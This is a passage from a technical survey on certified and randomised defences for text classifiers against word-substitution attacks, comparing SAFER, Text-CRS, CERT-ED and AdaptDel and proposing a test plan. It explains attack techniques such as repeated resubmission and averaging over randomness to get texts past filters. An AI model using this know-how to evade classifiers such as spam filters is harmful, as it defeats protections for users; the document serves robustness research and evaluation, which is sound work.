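Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, gave each type of change its own kind of randomness. They work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and measure the permitted change differently in each case:

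| Change | Random copies | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Swap words, favouring close synonyms | The sum of the synonyms' ranks in each word's list |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffle all words and add normal noise to the embeddings | The places moved, and the distance between embeddings |
| Deletion | Shuffle all words and blank some at random | The places moved, and the number of words deleted |

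For synonyms, a limit of 200 in a 50-word sentence would let an attacker replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. Close synonyms are favoured because "excellent", for example, is a better substitute for "good" than "admirable" is. SAFER instead treats all the words in a perturbation set as equally likely.

Insertion is the hardest to interpret. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two labels have vote shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the largest permitted distance is

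(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 97.7% and 2.3%, the limit is about 2. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at this distance, BERT withstands about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words in embedding space, and only 11% of those drawn from the closest 50. An attacker who can insert any word would often exceed the limit with a single insertion.

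With BERT on IMDB, their best certified accuracies were 89.6% for synonyms, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. These are close to the undefended model's 91.5% on ordinary text. However, the table doesn't state how large a change they cover, and separate plots show that certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, then drops abruptly to zero. The 89.6% is therefore not comparable with SAFER's 87.35%, which holds for every combination of listed synonyms.

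The high certified accuracy against reordering probably reflects IMDB more than the defence. Randomly shuffling a whole review removes its word order, so an attacker can't gain by moving words. Certified accuracy was still 91.8% with full shuffling, because the words alone usually reveal whether a reviewer liked a film. MNLI would be a much harder test, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but a premise can entail one without entailing the other.

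Zhang and colleagues also tested their synonym defence on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended BERT. The defence certified the correct label for 84.4% of these reviews, and SAFER certified it for 83.8%. Because TextFooler chose its changes to fool the undefended model, the test does not show how either defence handles an attack aimed at it. The certificates guarantee that further small changes to the altered reviews will not change the label, but they do not rule out every attack on the original reviews.

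#### AdaptDel: one guarantee for all edits

*CERT-ED* (2024) uses a simpler form of randomness that handles substitutions, insertions and deletions together. It deletes words at random and classifies what remains. The original and attacked texts become identical again when a word the attacker inserted is deleted from the attacked text, or a word the attacker removed is deleted from the original. The method certified more changes than RanMASK did, with better accuracy, on four of five datasets.

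*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach. It criticises methods like Text-CRS because guarantees about distances between embeddings typically don't cover even one arbitrary edit.

For a fixed deletion rate *r*, suppose the original text has *m* words, the altered text has *m*′, and the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both has *c*. If *p* is the correct label's share of the vote on the original, its share on the altered text is at least about

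*r*^(m′ − m) × (*p* − 1 + *r*^(m − c)).

(This leaves out a term that Huang and colleagues put at less than one in ten million.) With two labels, the result has to be above 0.5. At a deletion rate of 90%, here is the share of the vote needed to withstand three edits:

- Three substitutions require more than 77.1%, because 0.9³ = 0.729 and *p* − 0.271 must exceed 0.5.
- Three insertions require more than 68.6%, because 0.729*p* must exceed 0.5.
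- Three deletions require more than 63.6%, because (*p* − 0.271)/0.729 must exceed 0.5.

Substitutions are the hardest edits to certify because each one removes a word and adds another. Even with a unanimous vote, a 90% deletion rate can certify at most six substitutions, since 0.9⁷ is below 0.5. A 95% rate can certify up to 13.

A high deletion rate suits long texts better than short ones. Deleting 95% of the words leaves an average of one word from a 20-word sentence and 50 from a 1,000-word review. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate as texts get longer. In the main IMDB test, it deleted at least 90% of the words and kept about 23 words of any review longer than average. For a 1,000-word review, that is a rate of 97.7%, high enough to certify up to 29 substitutions if the vote is unanimous. Because inserting or deleting words changes a text's length, and therefore its rate, Huang and colleagues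 needed a new proof that allows for different rates on the original and edited texts.

The IMDB results show how much accuracy is lost with each gain. Huang and colleagues ran all these methods with RoBERTa, using 1,000 copies for each prediction, another 4,000 for each certificate, and a 95% confidence level. Reviews that a method misclassified count as zero in the average.

| Method | Share of words hidden or deleted | Original accuracy | Average number of edits certified |
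|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 93.5% | none |
| RanMASK (substitutions only) | 90% | 86.9% | 2.33 |
| CERT-ED | 90% | 88.3% | 2.35 |
| AdaptDel | at least 50% | 94.6% | 0.34 |
| AdaptDel | at least 80% | 90.6% | 1.61 |
| AdaptDel | at least 90% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| AdaptDel | at least 95% | 85.3% | 4.26 |

(One published table lists the IMDB results under the name of a spam collection, but the AdaptDel figures match those given for IMDB elsewhere in the study.)

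The guarantees in the table are too small to cover a typical attack on a long review. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against undefended BERT, it changed about 13 words in the average IMDB review. The strongest setting in the table certifies only about a third as many edits on average.

Huang and colleagues also report that their methods increased the number of certified texts around a typical input by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to only about five more certified edits, because an attacker who may replace any word with any other has several million options for each edit. The largest gains came on collections of spam and unreliable news, where a version with separately tuned rates for different lengths certified more than 10 edits on average. On IMDB, the same version certified 2.77, slightly fewer than ordinary AdaptDel.

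#### When the correct answer should change

The guarantees of RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel cover any replacement word, including one that reverses the meaning. If a classifier has a one-word certificate for "a great film", it must give the same label to "a dreadful film". The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that one of the two phrases gets the wrong label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance, the number of words added, removed or replaced, is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

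This matters most for short texts, where one word often decides the label. Long reviews usually contain other evidence, so a classifier can reasonably ignore a few edits. SAFER largely avoids the difficulty by allowing only close synonyms, but an attacker can escape the guarantee by using a word that isn't on its synonym list.

The studies of SAFER, RanMASK, Text-CRS and AdaptDel report no certificates on MR or MNLI. Results on MR should be close to those on SST-2. MNLI is likely to be harder, because changing one word of a hypothesis can change the correct label. A guarantee against arbitrary one-word changes would therefore require the classifier to misclassify some of those cases.

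## What should a sound test of a randomised classifier measure?

A sound test should measure how often the classifier mislabels the attacker's finished text on random draws that the attacker's search never used. An ordinary classifier always gives a text the same label, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. But a randomised classifier may label the same text correctly on one submission and wrongly on the next, so the experimenter has to decide how many wrong labels count as a successful attack. Studies of text defences rarely state this decision, though it can change the result by tens of percentage points.

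### Three ways to count success

Write *p* for the probability that the classifier labels a finished text correctly on one new draw. Each text has its own *p*, and an experimenter can turn these values into an accuracy figure in different ways:

- One-draw accuracy is the average of *p* over all the test texts.
- Majority-vote accuracy is the share of texts with *p* above 0.5, assuming two labels and a vote over very many copies.
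- Repeated-try accuracy is the average of *p*^N, the chance that the classifier gets a text right N times in a row.

Suppose the classifier mislabels a sentence 10% of the time. An attacker who submits it 20 times will see at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A test based on a vote over many copies would still count the sentence as safe, because the vote is almost always right.

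The measures can differ widely over a whole test set. Here are 100 invented texts:

| Number of texts | Correct on one draw | Expected correct, one draw | Correct by vote | Expected correct in all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 90% | 27 | 30 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 87 | 90 | 53.6 |

The same classifier has an accuracy of 87%, 90% or 54% under different measures. Which figure matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer who needs to get only one message past a filter can keep trying, so repeated-try accuracy matters. If the system reads each text only once, one-draw accuracy is enough. Majority-vote accuracy describes a system that votes. Wang and colleagues' system classifies a single rewriting, so a vote would measure a different defence that needs more computation.

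An experimenter can't work out from one-draw accuracy how many sentences a classifier would label correctly on every one of 20 tries. When Wang and colleagues rewrote each finished TextFooler example from SST-2 once, plain BERT labelled 59.6% correctly. If each sentence always gets the same answer, accuracy over 20 tries is also 59.6%, but if each sentence has an independent 59.6% chance of being labelled correctly on each try, that accuracy is practically zero. The experimenter would have to submit each sentence repeatedly to find the true figure.

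### Judging a defence by its average output

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu propose a rule for such tests in *Stochastic Security*, their study of a randomised image defence. Write T(x) for the randomly transformed input and f for the classifier's raw scores. They judge the defence by

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

the average score over all the random transformations. The predicted label is the one with the highest average. F always gives the same answer to the same input, even though T is random, so an attack on F either works or doesn't. Nobody can compute F exactly, but the mean over H random copies gets as close as the experimenter likes if H is large enough.

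Their reason is that experimenters had often declared an attack successful after a single draw, or after the 10 to 30 draws that the attack itself used. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found many images whose labels varied when they averaged about 10 draws but were consistently correct with about 150. If an attack checks such an image at hundreds of steps, the classifier will probably mislabel it at some point by chance. Under the old practice, that would count as a success, even though the image doesn't fool the classifier when enough draws are averaged.

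The rule also requires the defender to average the deployed system's outputs. Otherwise, users get a less reliable classifier than the one tested. If the system uses single draws, F can hide the errors that a persistent attacker would exploit.

The experimenter also has to combine the draws the way the system does, because averaging scores and counting votes can give different labels. Suppose a review's score for "positive" is 0.55 on 60% of draws and 0.10 on the other 40%. "Positive" wins the vote, but the average score is 0.37, so a system that averages scores labels the review "negative".

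### Attackers who try again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the gain from resubmission the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the predicted label and another chance to submit the same input, without scores or a search.

They compared a random defence with a copy that uses the same random noise for every prediction. On a single try, the two have the same expected accuracy. After N tries, the fixed copy's accuracy is unchanged because it repeats its answers, while the random version's falls to the average of *p*^N, where *p* is its chance of classifying a given text correctly on one try. Since *p*^N is never larger than *p*, the random version can't score higher than the fixed copy.

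To measure the loss, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of every test picture in CIFAR-10. They divided the copies into groups of *n* and took the most common label in each group as one prediction of a smoothed classifier. Even without adversarial changes to the pictures, the random version did worse than the fixed one at every group size they tested, including the 100 copies that the original smoothing method used.

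Voting reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. For the sentence with a 10% error rate, a vote over five copies is wrong 0.9% of the time, so an attacker has a 16% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. With 25 copies, that chance is less than one in 100,000. But if the classifier gets a sentence right on only 52% of draws, an attacker has an 88% chance of at least one error in 20 tries even with a vote over 1,000 copies.

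Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that randomness does not make these defences robust. They used PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, on three randomised image defences and on non-random versions of them. For the smoothed classifier, the difference between the two versions disappeared once it used about five noisy copies. For a defence that cleans up noisy pictures with an energy-based model, the two versions performed nearly identically throughout.

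The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. It kept 88% accuracy with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two fixed patterns, and 88% with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise removal, which is deterministic. The 21-point gap between one fixed pattern and random noise still needs an explanation. Perhaps few pictures can fool the classifier under all three patterns. Or perhaps the attack failed because the noise changed between steps, in which case an attack that averaged over the three patterns would do better.

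Lucas and colleagues' advice to avoid randomness doesn't carry over directly to text. Fixing the random choices would stop an attacker from gaining by resubmitting a text, but it would also give TextFooler consistent scores to guide its search. Their argument covers only attackers with full access to the model, and they cite earlier work in which randomness helped against attackers who could only send queries.

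A text service could instead derive its random choices from the text itself, so that resubmitting a sentence always gives the same answer. But an attacker could probably get a new draw by adding a comma. To measure repeated-try accuracy, the experimenter would have to submit trivially different copies of each sentence.

### Lucky draws during the search

A search also gives the attacker many tries, so it can end on a text that fooled the classifier only by chance. Hoang and colleagues dealt with this when they tested AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the classifier, against a hard-label attack. The attack starts with a heavily altered text that gets the wrong label. It moves the text back towards the original until the correct label returns, and keeps the last version that got the wrong label. With a noisy classifier, a chance error can lead the attack too far back, to a text that the classifier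 usually labels correctly.

They therefore submitted each finished text five more times and used the most common label. Accuracy was 58.3% without the defence and 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7% with increasing amounts of noise.

Five draws are enough for clear cases but not for close ones. If the classifier gets a text right 90% of the time, the majority of five draws is wrong 0.9% of the time. If it gets the text right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 32% of the time, and it takes about 65 draws to bring that error rate below 5%. Close cases are common here because the attack stops at the boundary between the labels.

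The high accuracies also don't show that adversarial texts are rare. An attacker who knew about the noise would repeat the check at every step of the search instead of moving on after one lucky label. Re-checking only the finished texts corrects the count of successes but doesn't make the attack any stronger.

Hoang and colleagues describe this re-check only for the hard-label attack and for HotFlip, the gradient attack. They do not mention it for their main results, which come from TextFooler, TextBugger and BertAttack, run with the public toolkit TextAttack. One result suggests that these tests counted a success at the first wrong label. When they attacked RanMASK, the defence that hides random words, without its vote, accuracy on AGNews fell to exactly 0% under all three attacks. A search that can stop at any wrong label would easily produce 0%. If they had submitted the finished texts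 again, such an unstable classifier would almost certainly have classified a few of the 1,000 correctly by chance.

An experimenter can check a toolkit's success rule by attacking a dummy classifier that ignores the text. The dummy gives the correct label with a score of 0.9 on a random 97% of queries, and the wrong label with the same score on the rest. Changing the text doesn't affect how often it errs, so its true one-draw accuracy under attack is 97%. If the toolkit reports a much lower accuracy, it is counting lucky draws as successful attacks.

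### Why figures from different papers don't compare

Published figures vary widely for SAFER, a defence that takes a vote over copies of a text in which words are randomly replaced with synonyms. These figures are all for BERT under TextFooler, and they include results from *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

| Collection | Study | No defence | With SAFER | Gain (points) |
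|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bao and colleagues | 12.4% | 88.1% | 75.7 |
| IMDB | Hoang and colleagues | 11.9% | 50.5% | 38.6 |
| SST-2 | Bao and colleagues | 39.8% | 75.6% | 35.8 |
| SST-2 | Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 6.3% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| MR | Bao and colleagues | 16.9% | 55.4% | 38.5 |
| MR | Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 5.4% | 10.8% | 5.4 |

On IMDB, the undefended figures differ by half a point and the defended ones by almost 38. The similar undefended figures are weak evidence that the two groups ran equally strong attacks, because both attacks broke nearly every review that BERT had labelled correctly, leaving little room for a difference in strength to show. The undefended figures also can't reveal differences in the number of random copies or the rule for counting lucky draws, since neither affects a classifier that always gives the same answer.

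The published settings for the two IMDB tests are as follows:

| Setting | Bao and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack software | TextFooler's original code | TextAttack |
| Share of words the attack may change | not stated | 10% |
| Query limit | not stated | 50 × length of the text |
| Longest text | not stated | 256 tokens |
| Texts attacked | not stated | 1,000 |
| Runs | average of five | not stated |
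| Copies per SAFER prediction | not stated | not stated |
| Running time, compared with plain BERT | 1.8 times (on MR) | 24 times (on IMDB) |

The attack limits probably can't explain the gap. Hoang and colleagues' limits should have made their attack weaker, yet it did far more damage to SAFER. The query limit also had little effect on average, since the attack used 1,262 queries per review and the limit for a 215-word review would have been at least 10,750. The limits could explain the gap only if Bao and colleagues had used even stricter ones without reporting them. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, at about 1.6 points for a rate of 50.5% on 1,000 reviews.

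The number of copies is a better candidate. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on IMDB, SAFER's accuracy was at most 28.2% without the vote and the special training, and between 43.1% and 50.5% with them. The running times suggest that the two groups used different numbers of copies but don't prove it, because a graphics processor can handle several copies of a short MR sentence at once with little extra time.

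The way SAFER combined its copies could matter even more. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on AGNews, SAFER kept 26.1% accuracy under TextFooler when it averaged scores and 78.6% when it counted votes, a difference large enough to cover the whole IMDB gap. Hoang and colleagues reported 46.7% for SAFER on AGNews, which is between those two figures. The combining method mattered much less for RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden, and there the two groups' results nearly agree. Zeng and colleagues got 47.3% or 51.9%, depending on the method, and Hoang and colleagues got 54.6%.

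The gap may also be partly due to how each paper counted a successful attack. When Rusert and Srinivasan tested another random defence, accuracy was 18% at the end of the search and 80% when they submitted the same texts again. If Bao and colleagues re-checked the finished reviews and Hoang and colleagues did not, that alone could produce a gap of this size.

Using SAFER's certificate, Ye and colleagues proved that 87.35% of their IMDB sample was safe as long as the attacker used only words on SAFER's synonym lists. The 88.1% agrees well with this. The 50.5% is consistent with it only if TextFooler often used words outside the lists, or if the system voted over too few copies for the certificate to apply. Running both versions of the attack on one copy of SAFER, and changing one setting at a time, would settle why the two figures differ.

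On SST-2 and MR, even the undefended models' accuracy under attack differs between studies. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used TextAttack's default settings and trained on 6,920 SST-2 sentences, while Bao and colleagues trained on about 67,000 items. The software probably matters more than the training data, since three groups using TextAttack all found that undefended BERT kept between 4.8% and 6.6% accuracy on SST-2. Subtracting the undefended accuracy doesn't make the results comparable, because SAFER's gain on SST-2 is 36 points in one study and 1 point in the other.

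### How recent studies test their defences

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested their own defence, PuRe, only with standard attacks, although it is partly random. The language model represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers. PuRe finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes it, because the researchers expect adversarial changes to exploit such directions. To save time, it finds the direction with an approximate method that starts from random numbers.

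On SST-2, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 6.3% for plain BERT, 24.5% for PuRe with the exact calculation and 30.4% for PuRe with the random one, so about three-quarters of the gain doesn't depend on randomness. Wang, Xiao and colleagues speculate that the rest occurs because an unpredictable calculation makes effective attacks harder to craft, and they conclude that randomisation improves robustness.

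On that explanation, noisy feedback misleads the attacker's search, but they did not test an attacker who averages repeated queries. An even simpler check would be to use the same random numbers for every query. If accuracy then fell from 30.4% to about 24.5%, the extra six points would come from noisy feedback. The comparison is less clear on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, where the random version scored 17.2% and the exact one 3.9%. The random version was also 6.4 points more accurate on unaltered pairs, so it had part of its advantage before any attack.

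They also tested AdvFooler, which kept 11.6% accuracy on SST-2 and 14.9% on MR under TextFooler, only 5 and 10 points more than plain BERT. Its designers had reported a gain of 37 points on IMDB. The defence may work better on long reviews, but TextAttack's default settings may also let the attack change more words than the 10% limit in the original test.

The benchmark by Wang and Lin has a similar gap. None of its eight defences randomises its input. Its only attacks are TextFooler and, on most datasets, TextBugger, and neither is used with the rescaling of scores discussed earlier.

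Both studies explain their choice of attacks partly by noting that TextAttack includes few methods published after 2021. But averaging and rescaling need no new attack, because an experimenter can apply either to the classifier's scores before passing them to an existing attack.

Both studies improved on many earlier ones by attacking the whole test set instead of a sample. With 1,821 SST-2 sentences, the standard error of PuRe's 30.4% is about 1.1 points. But if an attack fails for systematic reasons, a larger sample only gives a more exact estimate of how well the wrong attack does.

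A few recent studies avoid the problem by proving robustness. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes a non-random defence that calculates limits on how much each output can change when each input number changes, and trains the model to keep those limits small. It certifies 84.3% accuracy on IMDB, about 17 points more than an older method that tracks the range of possible values through the network. The result covers attackers who know the defence, provided they use synonyms from a fixed set. The paper works out the method for LSTMs, convolutional networks and a newer design called S4, but not for BERT. AdaptDel (2025) certifies a random defence, but only against a few edits.

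Results for images show how much vulnerability a standard attack can miss. In *Stochastic Security*, the defended classifier correctly labelled 84.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 78.9% of pictures altered by an attack on the undefended classifier. An attack that averaged over the defence's randomness, with the same limit on visible changes, reduced accuracy to 54.9%. Testing only the first attack would have shown a loss of 5 percentage points, when the real loss was at least 29.

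### A test plan

The following plan is for a defence like Wang and colleagues', which rewrites suspicious texts at random and classifies them once. The estimated running times are based on ADFAR's speed of 18.1 milliseconds per MR sentence.

1. Decide what counts as a success before running any attack. For this system, the main measure should be one-draw accuracy on new random draws, with accuracy over 20 tries as a second measure. Run the dummy classifier through the software to find out whether it counts lucky draws.

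2. Attack the undefended classifier and the defended one on the same texts, with the same limits on words and queries. If the undefended figure is far from other groups' results, as with SST-2 above, the software or its settings probably differ, and comparisons with those groups will mislead.

3. Run the averaging attack with *k* = 1, 5, 20 and 50 copies, and let the query limit grow in proportion to *k*. If accuracy is still falling at 50, double *k* until the change is smaller than the sampling error. This would show whether five copies were too few. The copies should come from the defence itself, by resubmitting the same text, so that each text goes through only one round of rewriting. At 166 queries per sentence for the ordinary attack, the four settings need about 12.6 million queries for 1,000 MR sentences, or 63 hours. The real cost could be several times higher, because failed searches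 run longer. With AdvFooler, TextFooler used about six times as many queries per IMDB review as it did without a defence.

4. Repeat the averaging attack with a fixed query limit if a real service would impose one. Hoang and colleagues' results show why this needs a separate test: averaging made their attack weaker under the usual limit and stronger with ten times as many queries. A single test would have supported either conclusion.

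5. Add examples prepared on the undefended classifier and a search that uses only texts the detector doesn't flag. If either does better than the averaging attack, the live search is missing changes that work, as it appears to have done on SST-2.

6. Try every small change on a few short sentences. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force check of this kind for images, which works only if the classifier is deterministic. A text version could use the same 20 sets of random choices for every candidate. A 20-word sentence with five usable synonyms per word has 100 one-word changes and 4,750 two-word changes. Testing them all takes 97,000 queries, about half an hour, so 50 sentences take a day. If this finds two-word changes that fool the classifier where TextFooler found none, the greedy search is at fault, and more copies won't repair it.

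7. Submit every finished text 200 more times, including those from failed searches, and record the share of correct labels. This identifies successes that were only luck and failures that a persistent attacker could turn into successes. For 1,000 sentences it takes about an hour. Do the same with the original texts, because a harmless sentence with a 1% error rate has an 18% chance of at least one wrong label in 20 tries, and the attack shouldn't get the credit for that.

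8. Combine the attacks by keeping the most damaging finished text for each original, and test those texts on another set of draws, so that unlucky results don't make accuracy look too low.

9. Report the uncertainty of each difference, using the fact that the attacks ran on the same texts. If one attack alone breaks *b* of *n* texts and the other alone breaks *c*, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. Suppose averaging breaks 80 of 1,000 sentences that the ordinary attack doesn't, and misses 20 that the ordinary attack breaks. The drop is 6 points with a standard error of 1.0, compared with about 2.2 for two separate samples. That is precise enough to detect most of the drops Wang and colleagues reported, though not the smallest ones on IMDB. Repeating the test with newly trained classifiers would show how much the result depends on a single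 training run.

Step 7 needs more draws if repeated tries are the main concern. If a classifier labels a text correctly 100 times out of 100, its error rate on that text could still be up to 3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with 20 tries would have up to a 46% chance of success. With 1,000 correct labels out of 1,000, the upper limit on that chance falls to about 6%.

The experimenter should also publish the finished texts, the number of correct labels for each, and the attack and defence settings. Other researchers could then calculate accuracy by whichever rule they prefer and quickly investigate disagreements like the one over SAFER.
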